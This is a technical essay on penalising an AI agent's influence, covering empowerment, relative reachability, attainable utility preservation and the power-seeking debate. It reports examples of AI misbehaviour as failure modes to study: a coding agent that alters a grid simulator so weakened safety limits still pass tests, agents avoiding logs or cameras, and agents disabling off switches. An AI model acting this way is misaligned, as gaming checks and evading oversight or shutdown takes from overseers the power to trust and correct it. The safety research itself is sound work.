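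Turner argues that if the conjecture is true, an agent with no incentive to gain power should have no catastrophic optimal policy. This needs a stronger premise than the one he wrote down. A commenter on *Human values are complicated and fragile* pointed out that he meant "if the optimal policy is catastrophic, then it's because of power-seeking", whereas the conjecture as he worded it only describes a tendency. A tendency allows exceptions, so an agent with no incentive to gain power could still have a catastrophic optimal policy.

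Turner put the probability of the conjecture at 70%. Assuming it is true, he gave an 85% chance that penalising changes in an agent's power would prevent catastrophe. The 85% applies to the idea carried out correctly, not to any particular equation. Multiplying the two gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and the penalty would prevent catastrophe.

### The virus and the power grid

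Krakovna doubted the conjecture. She pointed out that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all devastate the world without anyone taking it over. Her main example is an AI that designs new viruses in a synthetic biology laboratory. If it carelessly lets one escape, the virus could kill most people on Earth. The AI gains nothing from this, so a penalty on becoming better at its job would discourage it from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic.

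Turner accepts that catastrophes can happen in other ways, such as an AI mismanaging a power grid and setting off a nuclear war. But he argues that such events are mostly accidents, whereas a goal that requires power gives a capable agent a reason to seek out a catastrophic plan. When another reader suggested that an agent might kill someone without gaining power, he asked why it would want to. He also expects a sufficiently intelligent system to avoid obvious damage as long as people can punish it or switch it off, which makes its power over them the main thing to control.

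This is a reasonable answer to the escaped virus if the AI is very competent and knows that an escape would lead to its shutdown. It is weaker if the AI is only fairly competent, and it doesn't cover cases where dangerous behaviour earns more reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

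This agent did what its reward favoured, without clumsiness or malice. It could already edit the code, so it gained no power in any ordinary sense. A penalty on changing the safety limits would discourage the plan, but a penalty on gaining power probably would not.

The two examples also make the penalty weight, λ, harder to set. Turner expects that designers can safely lower λ from a high value until the agent does something useful, provided that a catastrophe takes much more power than the job, such as ten times as much. In the virus laboratory and the grid's control software, a catastrophe takes no more power than the job. An AI can't design viruses without access to viruses, and the careful version has the same access as the careless one. A penalty on the *level* of influence would keep the AI out of the laboratory, which may be the right policy but would also prevent it from designing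 viruses.

### Do most goals lead to power?

Turner's conjecture depends on an older idea, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the best-known arguments for it, in 2008 and 2012. The usual examples are survival, resources and information. A robot that has been destroyed, for instance, can't fetch coffee or pursue most other goals. Many researchers now group these intermediate goals as forms of power.

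If most agents tend to seek power, designers have a reason to worry about it even when they don't know an AI's goals. Otherwise, an influence penalty protects against a tendency that most agents don't have.

Several researchers have tried to prove versions of it. In a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent allocates resources among separate regions of the world. In 2021, Turner and his colleagues published a more general result about the best policies for most reward functions in a class of simplified environments.

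In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to such theorems and applies them to both of these models. According to Tarsney's summary, Thorstad concludes that the theorems don't strongly support fears of a catastrophe. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, accepts that some goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them. He also warns against making power useful by definition, which happens if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost.

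Turner's theorems cover only optimal policies in environments that the agent can observe completely. He concedes that this is unrealistic for real agents, but still finds the results informative. He later added a more basic warning to his argument for the conjecture, writing that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as the agent's goal, because reward only reinforces some of the computations inside a system during training. If so, an influence penalty would train habits of avoiding powerful positions rather than a wish to have little influence, and those habits might not carry over to positions unlike the ones in training.

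### What can be predicted about an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney tries to find the part of instrumental convergence that still holds despite these objections. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Nobody knows how the agent values each outcome, so he treats the values as random. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of values is ruled out and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

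An agent's power, for Tarsney, is the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. One position can offer more power than another in four ways:

| What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | Chooses it more often than not |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to shift the odds further in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
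| The same as the first row, but only after swapping the names of some outcomes | Chooses it at least half the time |
| The same as the second row, but only after swapping the names of some outcomes | Chooses it more often than not |

An agent that would choose the stronger position may also give something up or take some risk to reach it. The first two comparisons give some support to the usual list of convergent goals. A destroyed agent can produce only one lottery, the one that follows from its absence, and a surviving agent could produce roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it.

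These comparisons require one position to include everything the other offers, but real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will tend to choose.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control, which can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others with a probability of one in twelve. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in A, where it can rule that outcome out and is sure to be satisfied, than in B, where it is satisfied 11 times in 12. But if the agent likes only one outcome, B is better, because it gets that outcome 25% of the time instead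 of 11%. Which position gives the agent more useful power therefore depends on its goal.

An influence penalty still has to give each position a single number. Empowerment is 0.152 bits at A and 0.133 bits at B, so a penalty on empowerment slightly favours B. That would push a hard-to-please agent toward the position where it has the better chance of getting what it wants. The difference is tiny here, but any other single number would also be wrong for some goals.

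The prediction gets stronger as more power becomes available. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and being nearly all-powerful is nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about an AI with a good chance of overwhelming power than about one in a world like today's, where nobody can have such power and pursuing it is risky.

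He leaves open what happens if agents care about their own actions as well as the outcomes. An agent that dislikes seeking power strongly enough might refuse to do it even when it would be useful. An influence penalty is meant to create such a dislike, so these results show what the penalty has to overcome, but they don't show that it would fail.

### When a limited agent does better

Marklund and colleagues make a different argument for limiting an AI, one that doesn't assume the AI seeks power. Since designers can't write down everything people care about, the agent pursues a *proxy*, an imperfect version of the true objective. The argument covers only objectives that depend on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

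Marklund and colleagues compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal. The first will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second will be very effective, and may rearrange the world into something people can't live in. The researchers place a safety threshold between the values of these two outcomes and count anything below it as catastrophic.

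Their first theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing a random goal. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and a random goal is worth about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer then has to supply about 4 million bits. D is divided by p because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives. For a real coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes.

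The theorem assumes that you can't learn anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another, which is far from true. A second version allows for groups of similar outcomes that share the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, because a whole group may be about as hard to reach as a single member. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the world stays roughly as it is", which an agent can often reach by doing very little. For such a group, p is close to 1, and the requirement shrinks to D.

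Their third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. However little information a designer can supply, some proxy and some degree of restraint will let the agent do better than the best policy chosen in complete ignorance. The theorem assumes only that some of the policies that look equally promising in complete ignorance turn out better than others. With too little restraint, the agent exploits errors in the proxy, and with too much, it learns nothing useful from the proxy.

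This supports limiting what an AI can do, but it doesn't specifically support an influence penalty. Marklund and colleagues restrain the agent by penalising it for departing from a harmless base policy, much as developers often keep a language model close to its original version during later training. Suppose the base policy for the water-carrying robot is to walk straight through the machine room without spraying. The robot then incurs no penalty for doing the same, even though it has its full 8 bits of influence. The theorem also shows only that a suitable proxy and degree of restraint exist, and gives no method for finding them.

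Its starting point is safest where an incompetent agent would do no harm. Marklund and colleagues argue that a coding agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone black out a city. An agent working with live viruses could do harm even by acting at random.

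## What goes wrong when empowerment is subtracted from the reward?

The simplest influence penalty subtracts the agent's empowerment at every step:

total reward at time t = R(s_t) − λ · E_n(s_t)

This gave sensible results for the robot with the water tank because each bit stood for one machine the robot could wet, so more bits meant more possible damage. The number of bits isn't usually such a good measure of possible damage.

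The effect of the penalty also depends on which form of empowerment is subtracted. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) adds empowerment to the task reward in two ways. The first uses effective empowerment. If this were subtracted instead, the agent could bring the penalty to zero by behaving predictably, without giving up any abilities. The second computes empowerment beforehand and adds it to each state as a fixed bonus. Subtracting that bonus instead gives the formula above, or something very close to it.

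### A button and twenty lamps

Amodei and colleagues imagined an agent that can cut the electricity to a million houses by pressing a button. It can press or not press, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. By comparison, an agent that can switch twenty independent lamps to any combination of on and off in one step can produce 2²⁰ outcomes, about a million, so it has 20 bits.

With λ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 per step at the button and 0.20 per step at the lamps. An agent that could do its job from either place would give up as much as 0.19 points of reward per step to work beside the button.

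Amodei and colleagues explain that empowerment measures "precision of control" more than total impact. An agent with one switch that can cut power to a million houses has 1 bit of empowerment. If each house had its own switch and the agent could set them all at once, it would have a million bits, although the worst it could do would still be to cut power to every house. An agent that can only release a virus or keep it sealed also has 1 bit, even if the virus could then spread in a million different ways, because the agent can't choose among them.

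Empowerment also depends on how reliable the agent's control is. A perfect switch gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment, and one that fails 10% of the time gives it 0.53. If the agent can swap a good power button for a faulty one, its penalty falls by almost half, but it can still black out the city. A penalty on empowerment therefore gives an agent a reason to prefer unreliable tools.

A designer could measure how far apart the outcomes are, instead of how many there are. The button would then count for a million houses and the panel for twenty lamps. But the designer would need a common unit for houses and lamps, and empowerment was appealing partly because it didn't need one. Choosing that unit is the same problem as choosing the deviation d in a change penalty.

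Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, suggested penalising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. In their example, the designer works out how much the future state differs from the present one in information or value, and penalises the agent according to how far its actions determine that difference. This helps with the lamps because, if switching a lamp loses nothing of value, the difference is zero whatever the agent does, and twenty lamps count for 0 bits. The button is still a problem because the agent can choose whether to cause a loss, and that choice counts as 1 bit whether the loss is a vase or a city's electricity. Leike and colleagues offered the idea as a direction for research and did not test it.

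### A person who takes notes

Empowerment can also be high when the agent affects almost nothing. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of someone who writes down everything the agent does.

Suppose an agent is locked in the two-by-two room from earlier, with five actions and a horizon of five steps. It can reach four cells, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If a person sits in the corner and records each action in a notebook, each of the 3,125 possible action sequences leaves a different record, and the agent's empowerment rises to the maximum of 11.6 bits.

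At λ = 0.01, the notebook adds 0.096 to the penalty at each step, or about 1.9 over twenty steps. If the agent loses less reward than that by shutting the door on the note-taker, it will shut the door. A security camera or a log file raises empowerment in the same way, so the penalty gives the agent an incentive to avoid the records people would use to check on it.

A designer could leave the notebook out of the outcome S′, which works if nobody acts on the notes. But if someone treats them as orders, the agent has real influence. The formula yields 11.6 bits in either case. The distinction matters for a system that only produces text, because it affects the world through the people and programs that read what it writes.

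### Breaking the vase to be rid of it

Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that an agent could destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Leike and colleagues agreed that minimising empowerment directly can create such perverse incentives.

Suppose a robot works beside a vase for twenty steps. It can break the vase or leave it, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Once the vase is broken, its empowerment is 0 bits. (Assume that the robot can't affect anything else, that rewards are not discounted and that the penalty applies after each action.) With λ at 0.1 points per bit, the robot loses 0.1 points per step while the vase is intact, or 2 points if it never breaks the vase. If it breaks the vase with its first action, it avoids the whole penalty.

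A large task reward doesn't necessarily protect the vase. If the robot earns 1,000 points for delivering a box, and can deliver it just as well among the pieces, it collects the 1,000 points either way and still gains 2 by breaking the vase. Only rewards that depend on the vase count:

- If the robot earns a reward at the end of the twenty steps for having flowers in the vase, it keeps the vase intact when the reward is above 2 points and breaks it when the reward is below 2.
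- If it can collect a flower reward of 3 points at the fifth step, it waits until then and breaks the vase afterwards, which saves the remaining 1.5 points.
- If breaking the vase uses up one step of work, the robot refrains only if that step is worth more than 2 points.

A designer can add a change penalty of more than 2 points for a broken vase. But the penalty must exceed λ times the number of bits times the number of steps left, so a robot that stays for 1,000 steps needs a penalty above 100 points. Discounting limits the penalty needed. With γ at 0.9, breaking the vase saves 0.88 points over twenty steps and never more than 1 point, however long the job lasts. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 10 points. A change penalty that large may also stop the robot from making changes its task requires.

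The robot could lower its penalty just as well by moving to where it can't reach the vase within the horizon, so it has a reason to destroy mainly the things it must keep working near. These may include people. If a person responds when the robot speaks, the robot has some influence over what that person does, and it loses that influence if the person leaves, stops listening or dies.

### Work takes influence

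Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, so an agent penalised for its empowerment has a reason to disable itself.

Suppose a cleaning robot carries a key and a full bucket, which together give it 5 bits of empowerment. Mopping the floor takes ten steps and earns the robot 1 point at the end, again without discounting. The penalty for the job is 10 × 5 × λ, so the robot mops only if λ is below 0.02.

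If λ is higher, the robot does better to pour the water away, push the key under a locked door or run down its battery than to stand still. An idle robot with a key and a bucket is still penalised for its 5 bits of empowerment, and each of these actions permanently removes some or all of that penalty.

Some designers might welcome part of this. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved for a range of simplified environments that most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids being switched off. A penalty on influence gives the agent less reason to resist. But a robot that switches itself off before it has mopped the floor is useless, and one that gets rid of its water by pouring it over the floor may do damage.

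The trouble comes from penalising the *level* of influence. A designer could penalise only the *gain* over a baseline:

penalty = λ · max(0, E_n(s_t) − E_n(b_t))

The stepwise baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with a no-op. With this baseline, the robot with the water tank is penalised for its 8 bits once, when it enters the machine room, and not for the steps it spends inside. It takes the corridor if λ is above about 0.017. If someone closes the corridor, it still crosses the room as long as λ is below about 0.091. The upper limit is about five times the lower one, the same ratio as for the level penalty, so λ is no harder to choose.

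The cleaning robot no longer has a reason to throw away its key, because it gets no penalty for keeping what it already has. For the same reason, a robot that stays among the machines for a hundred steps gets no larger penalty than one that hurries through. The designer also has to know what would happen if the robot did nothing. A robot on a moving walkway toward the machines gets no penalty when it arrives, since it would have arrived anyway.

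The starting state is a worse baseline here. Suppose the robot picks up a key that adds 2 bits to its influence. If the penalty depends on its total influence compared with the start, the robot can cancel the penalty for the key by breaking two vases to bring its influence back down.

A designer could instead penalise only the *excess* over what the task needs:

penalty = λ · max(0, E_n(s_t) − E_need(t))

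E_need(t) is the influence the agent would have at time t under a plan that completes the task with the least influence. When the corridor is open, the robot can water the plants without ever being able to wet a machine, so all 8 bits in the machine room are excess. When the corridor is closed, the task requires those 8 bits, so the robot can cross the room without penalty. A designer can therefore make λ as large as they like without stopping the robot from doing its task.

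This takes the most work from the designer, who has to find a low-influence plan for the task before setting the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, used an easier rule with a similar purpose. They gave agents an extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, tried eight weights for it from 0.3 to 1,000, and kept the highest one at which the agent still did its present job. Agents that computed the extra reward exactly had to earn the full task reward, and those that approximated it had to earn at least 90%. Finding the weight by trial and error is fine in a small simulated world but risky where a failed trial does real harm.

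An excess penalty can still encourage the robot to break the vase. The plan with the least influence may be to smash the vase first and then work among the pieces. Leaving the vase intact then counts as 1 bit of excess influence. The designer would have to rule out destructive plans, which requires some other way of recognising destruction. Open-ended tasks are also a problem. An agent told to earn as much money as possible can always use more influence, so none of its influence counts as excess.

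| Penalty on | What the designer must know | Saved by breaking the vase (λ = 0.1, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Level | What the agent could do from each state | 2 |
| Gain, ignoring losses | The same, plus what doing nothing would lead to | 0 |
| Gain, with credit for losses | The same, plus what doing nothing would lead to | 0.1 |
| Excess over need | The same as for the level, plus a low-influence plan for the task | 2 if that plan breaks the vase, 0 if it doesn't |

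Krakovna and her co-authors also proposed a formal test. They set the task reward to zero, leaving only the extra term, and check whether any policy scores better than the default of doing nothing. If one does, the extra term gives the agent an incentive to interfere. The level penalty fails, because doing nothing beside the vase scores −2 and breaking it scores 0. The gain penalty passes if it ignores losses, because doing nothing scores 0 and no policy can score more.

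### How far ahead to look

Each of these forms needs a horizon, and the wrong one can change the result completely. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that the choice is arbitrary and ignores how heavily the agent discounts the future. It also notes that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows.

For example, a shuttle might run between a central station and two platforms and have to move at every step. From the station, it can go to either platform, so its empowerment is 1 bit at a horizon of one step. After two steps it must be back at the station, so its empowerment is 0 bits. This pattern continues indefinitely, with 1 bit at every odd horizon and 0 bits at every even one. A designer who happens to pick an even horizon would conclude that the shuttle has no influence.

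The paper's other objection is that empowerment counts only where the agent ends up. Suppose a robot first enters one of two rooms and then one of two courtyards. In one building, each room leads to a single courtyard. In another, both rooms lead to both courtyards, so the robot can choose its room and its courtyard separately. At the entrance, its empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at either horizon, although it has two possible routes in one and four in the other. (A penalty on the level would pick up the difference one step later, once the robot has entered a room.)

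*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* suggests that empowerment might be adjusted to count whole sequences of states produced by an agent following a fixed rule. A shuttle that always returns to the same platform has two such sequences, so its adjusted empowerment would be 1 bit at every horizon.

A sharp cut-off also lets the agent keep influence beyond the horizon without penalty. If the horizon is five steps, a power button six steps away adds nothing to the penalty. The agent can leave the button there and incur the penalty only during the last few steps before pressing it. Adding up empowerment over many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones, would make the cut-off more gradual, but the designer would still have to choose the weights.

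Researchers who use empowerment as a reward can adjust the horizon until the agent behaves well. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), for example, looked informally for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect in each experiment. This is harder with a penalty, because the designer wants to prevent a rare disaster, and a few trial runs without one are weak evidence that the horizon was long enough.

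According to the same paper, the amount of noise has to suit the horizon. Suppose four actions move a robot to four points a metre apart. If the noise in its movement is about a centimetre, its empowerment is 2 bits. If the noise is about ten metres, the possible outcomes overlap almost entirely and its empowerment is only about 0.02 bits. When the noise is very small compared with the distances between outcomes, empowerment is near its maximum everywhere.

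### What counts as the state

The agent's empowerment over the panel of twenty lamps depends on what the designer records, even though the agent can do the same things in each case. It is 20 bits if the designer records each lamp separately, 4.4 bits if the designer records only how many are lit (21 possible outcomes), and 1 bit if the designer records only whether the room is dark.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes how an agent may count only part of the resulting state, because its sensors are limited or because it chooses to ignore some of their readings. The paper also describes earlier work that evolved an agent's sensors and penalised it for each one, in which sensors that added little empowerment reliably disappeared. When empowerment is subtracted from the reward, a sensor that reveals the agent's effects increases the penalty,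 so an agent whose penalty depends on its own sensor readings can reduce it by covering its camera.

Using the full state prevents that trick, but too much detail can hide differences in empowerment. If the description includes every speck of dust on the floor, each of the 3,125 action sequences disturbs the dust differently. The agent then has 11.6 bits of empowerment in both the locked room and an open hall, even if nobody records the dust.

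Lindner and colleagues, writing about change penalties, repeat Armstrong and Levinstein's advice to avoid describing the world in too much detail. They add that an advanced system may perform better by revising its own description of the world, and the designer would then no longer control how detailed it is.

Features that the agent can't affect cause less trouble. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) considers a world with one feature that actions can change and another that changes by itself. The actions that achieve maximum empowerment are the same whatever the second feature is doing, so a ticking clock doesn't disturb the measure, though it can disturb a change penalty. But features outside the agent's control can determine how much harm it could do. The power button gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment both on a mild afternoon and on a freezing night, when a blackout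 could kill people.

### Penalising the loss of influence

A penalty on influence can lead an agent to break a vase, so a natural alternative is to penalise any *loss* of empowerment compared with the baseline. Breaking the vase would then incur a penalty, because it would reduce the robot's empowerment from 1 bit to 0.

Krakovna and colleagues considered this in their 2018 paper and found that it would miss some side effects. Empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not on which ones. Suppose the agent can now reach eight states, and could also have reached eight if it had done nothing, but only seven states are in both sets. The agent has lost access to one state and gained access to another. Its empowerment is 3 bits in both cases, so the penalty is zero.

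In their example, an agent in the sushi restaurant takes the sushi off the conveyor belt and puts a vase there instead, so the sushi survives and the vase breaks at the end of the belt. The agent's empowerment could stay the same, in which case it would receive no extra penalty for destroying the vase. Krakovna and her co-authors repeated the objection in 2020 and said it was unclear to them how to define an empowerment-based measure that would avoid both this problem and the incentive to interfere.

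Their own alternative, *relative reachability*, measures how much harder each possible state is to reach now than from the baseline, counts any improvement as zero, and averages the results. If the world has sixteen states and the agent has permanently lost access to one, the penalty is 1/16 before weighting, regardless of what the agent has gained in exchange.

Substitution also weakens the gain penalty, and the consequences may be worse. If an agent gives up control of one lamp and takes control of the power button in the same step, its empowerment stays at 1 bit, so it incurs no penalty.

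Penalising only losses does not address the original worry about influence. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an agent that could disable its own off switch. When they compared the agent with one that had done nothing from the start, penalties that counted only lost reachability or lost attainable utility let it disable the switch. Penalties that counted gains as well as losses prevented this, but the researchers noted that such penalties can also hinder useful changes.

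### Which faults would a better measure remove?

An ideal penalty would replace bits with the worst harm the agent could do from its present position, in units everyone accepts. The power button would then count for far more than the lamps, and for more on a freezing night than on a mild afternoon. A note-taker who files the notes away would add nothing to the penalty. These faults therefore come from the information measure, which counts distinguishable outcomes without regard to what they are.

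The penalty would only partly solve the problem of substitution. It would detect trading a lamp for the power grid, but not trading one vase for another of equal value, because the total would be the same. Any measure that combines everything into a single number before comparing it with the baseline has this fault. Comparing states separately avoids it, as does comparing goals separately, which is how attainable utility preservation (AUP) works.

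The robot would still gain by breaking the vase, because it can do less harm beside a broken vase than beside an intact one. It would also still gain by running down its battery. Any accurate measure of influence falls when the agent destroys what it could have affected, so a level penalty based on such a measure rewards the destruction. To remove that incentive, a designer has to either change the form of the penalty, for example by penalising only increases in influence, or add a change penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from destruction.

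The designer would also have to decide how far ahead to look and what to include in the model. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* prefers a measure based on the rewards an agent could earn, partly because it uses a discount rate instead of a fixed number of steps. With that measure, the shuttle's influence converges as the discount rate approaches 1, but the designer still has to choose the rate and decide which rewards to count.

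## Can influence be measured by the goals an agent could achieve?

An agent that gives up control of a lamp and takes control of a power button has the same empowerment as before. A designer has to compare the agent's options one at a time, instead of counting them, to detect the exchange. Krakovna's group at DeepMind compared the states an agent could reach, and Turner's group compared the goals it could achieve. Turner later defined power as a single number, averaged over many goals.

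### Which states can the agent still reach?

The simplest way to detect irreversible damage is to check whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues rejected this test in 2018 because a penalty based on it reaches its maximum after one irreversible act. A robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking others.

Their relative reachability measure checks every state, not just the baseline. In a world without randomness, the reachability of state x from state s is

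R(s; x) = γᵣᴺ

N is the smallest number of steps in which the agent can get from s to x, and γᵣ is a discount factor for distance. If γᵣ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729. If γᵣ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and every state the agent can get to has a reachability of 1. A state it can never get to has a reachability of 0. The penalty is then

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

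The sum runs over all |S| states, and b is the baseline state. Taking the maximum with 0 discards any state that has become easier to reach.

Suppose a robot moves freely around a room of eight cells that contains one vase. The room has 16 states, because the robot can be in any cell with the vase either intact or broken. With γᵣ at 1, breaking the vase makes the eight states with an intact vase permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 8/16, or 0.5. With two vases there are 32 states. The penalty for breaking one is still 0.5, and the penalty for breaking both is 24/32, or 0.75.

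So the measure distinguishes one broken vase from two, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, and learning the weights from human feedback. That could correct the problem, but it would require information about what people want.

Relative reachability shares features with both a change penalty and an influence penalty. Like an influence penalty, it depends on what the agent could do next. But it counts only the agent's lost ability to reach states, so it protects the surroundings, as a change penalty does. A robot that picks up a key, or carries a full tank of water among the machines, can still reach every state it could reach before, so its penalty is zero when γᵣ is 1.

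The exact measure also takes too much computation for anything much larger than a toy world, because it requires calculating the reachability of every state from every other. A room with twenty lamps has about a million states and about a trillion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states.

### From states to goals

Reaching a particular state is only one kind of goal. An agent may also care how soon it arrives, how long it stays or what it passes on the way, and a reward function can express all of this. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the list of states with a list of *auxiliary rewards*, which are used only to measure what the agent could achieve if it pursued them.

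The full formula for the agent's reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn from auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and pursued that reward as well as possible afterwards.
- Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the same amount if it did nothing for one step first.
- The vertical bars turn each difference into a positive number, so a gain and a loss of the same size count equally.
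- The sum under the division line is everything the agent could earn after doing nothing. Dividing by it turns the penalty into a proportion, so doubling all the auxiliary rewards changes nothing.
- λ is the penalty weight.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary rewards, each worth 1 point and available only once. The first is for putting flowers in a vase, which takes four steps, and the second is for reaching a window, which takes two. The third is for fetching a book from a locked storeroom. The robot has no key, but one is passing on a conveyor belt and will be out of reach after this step. Once the robot had the key, fetching the book would take six more steps.

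With γ at 0.9, doing nothing leaves the robot able to earn 0.9⁴ = 0.656 for the flowers, 0.9² = 0.810 for the window and nothing for the book, or 1.466 in total. With λ at 0.5, the penalties are as follows:

| Action | Flowers | Window | Book | Total change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.656 | 0.810 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 0 | 0.810 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.224 |
| Take the key | 0.656 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.181 |
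| Step toward the window, away from the vase | 0.590 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.053 |

The robot loses points both for breaking the vase, which destroys an option, and for taking the key, which creates one. It also loses a few points for walking, because each step brings some goals closer and moves others away. A higher discount factor makes the penalty for walking much smaller. With γ at 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, the penalty is only 0.002 for the step toward the window, compared with 0.249 for breaking the vase.

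Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability and AUP belong to the same family of measures, which add up differences in value between the baseline and the present state. If the designer gives AUP one auxiliary reward for each state, worth 1 point for reaching it, AUP becomes relative reachability, except for the choice of baseline and that AUP counts gains as well as losses. Whether to count gains is a separate choice, so a designer could also count gains in reachability, or only losses in attainable utility.

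### Why AUP penalises gains as well as losses

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at what people want. They penalise gains so that designers can still correct the agent. Suppose a factory robot expects someone to switch it off unless it hides. It can't achieve anything once it is off, so hiding raises every auxiliary value compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would therefore not discourage it from hiding.

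Turner worked through such a case in the first version of AUP, which he published in 2018 under the name TurnTrout. A person is 95% likely to switch the agent off, and the agent can disable the switch, switch itself off or do nothing. If it does nothing, it has a 5% chance of staying on, so it can expect 0.05 points on each auxiliary reward. Disabling the switch raises this to 1, a change of 0.95, and switching itself off lowers it to 0, a change of 0.05.

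This version divides each change by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. The example sets that impact at 0.5, so the penalties are 1.9 for disabling the switch and 0.1 for the agent switching itself off. The task is worth at most 1 point, so no action with a penalty above 1 is worth taking, and the agent leaves the switch alone.

If the person is only 0.1% likely to switch the agent off, the penalties are reversed. The agent's penalty is 0.002 for disabling the switch and about 2 for switching itself off. It could then disable the switch with little penalty if it had some reason to. But if it sees the person reach for the switch, doing nothing now leads to shutdown, and the penalty for disabling the switch rises to nearly 2.

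Penalising losses also removes an agent's incentive to break a vase to reduce its influence. Under a penalty on the level of empowerment, a robot that had to work beside a vase for twenty steps could avoid 2 points of penalty by breaking it. Under AUP, the robot receives no penalty for standing beside an intact vase, and breaking it incurs a penalty of 0.224 points in the example above. This holds as long as at least one auxiliary reward depends on the vase being whole.

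The robot would receive a larger penalty for running down its battery. Every auxiliary value would fall to zero, so the fraction in the formula would be 1 and the penalty would be exactly λ. The same penalty applies when finishing the task also ends the episode. If the task is worth 1 point, the agent gets 1 − λ for completing it, so it never does when λ is above 1.

A commenter on TurnTrout's post objected that penalising gains could "cripple" an agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. The commenter also pointed out that the same switch could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. A penalty on gains discourages removing the switch in both cases, because the auxiliary values don't depend on its purpose.

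### Opportunities that wait

The penalty for taking the key was large because the key was about to disappear. If the key were lying on a table, a robot that did nothing for one step could still take it on the next. Fetching the book would then be worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478 after doing nothing and 0.531 after taking the key. The penalty would fall from 0.181 to 0.014.

This follows from the definition of Q, which assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after the first step. A resource within easy reach therefore counts almost as if the agent already had it. For example, a robot standing at the door with a full bucket of water can already wet the electronics in two steps, so walking in changes its attainable utility very little. AUP would discourage the robot from acquiring a bucket that would otherwise go away, but would do little to stop it from carrying a bucket into the room.

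Turner and colleagues found this fault in an example with an off switch. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, disabling the switch immediately is worth 10 points. Doing nothing on the first step is worth 9, because an agent pursuing that reward would disable the switch on the second. The measured change is therefore 1 point, although the difference between staying on and being shut down is 10.

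To fix this, they simulate the agent staying idle for several steps before comparing the values. By then the agent that disabled the switch is still on and the agent that didn't is off, so the penalty includes the whole difference. This helps when the opportunity runs out during the simulated wait, but not with a key on a table, which is still there at the end.

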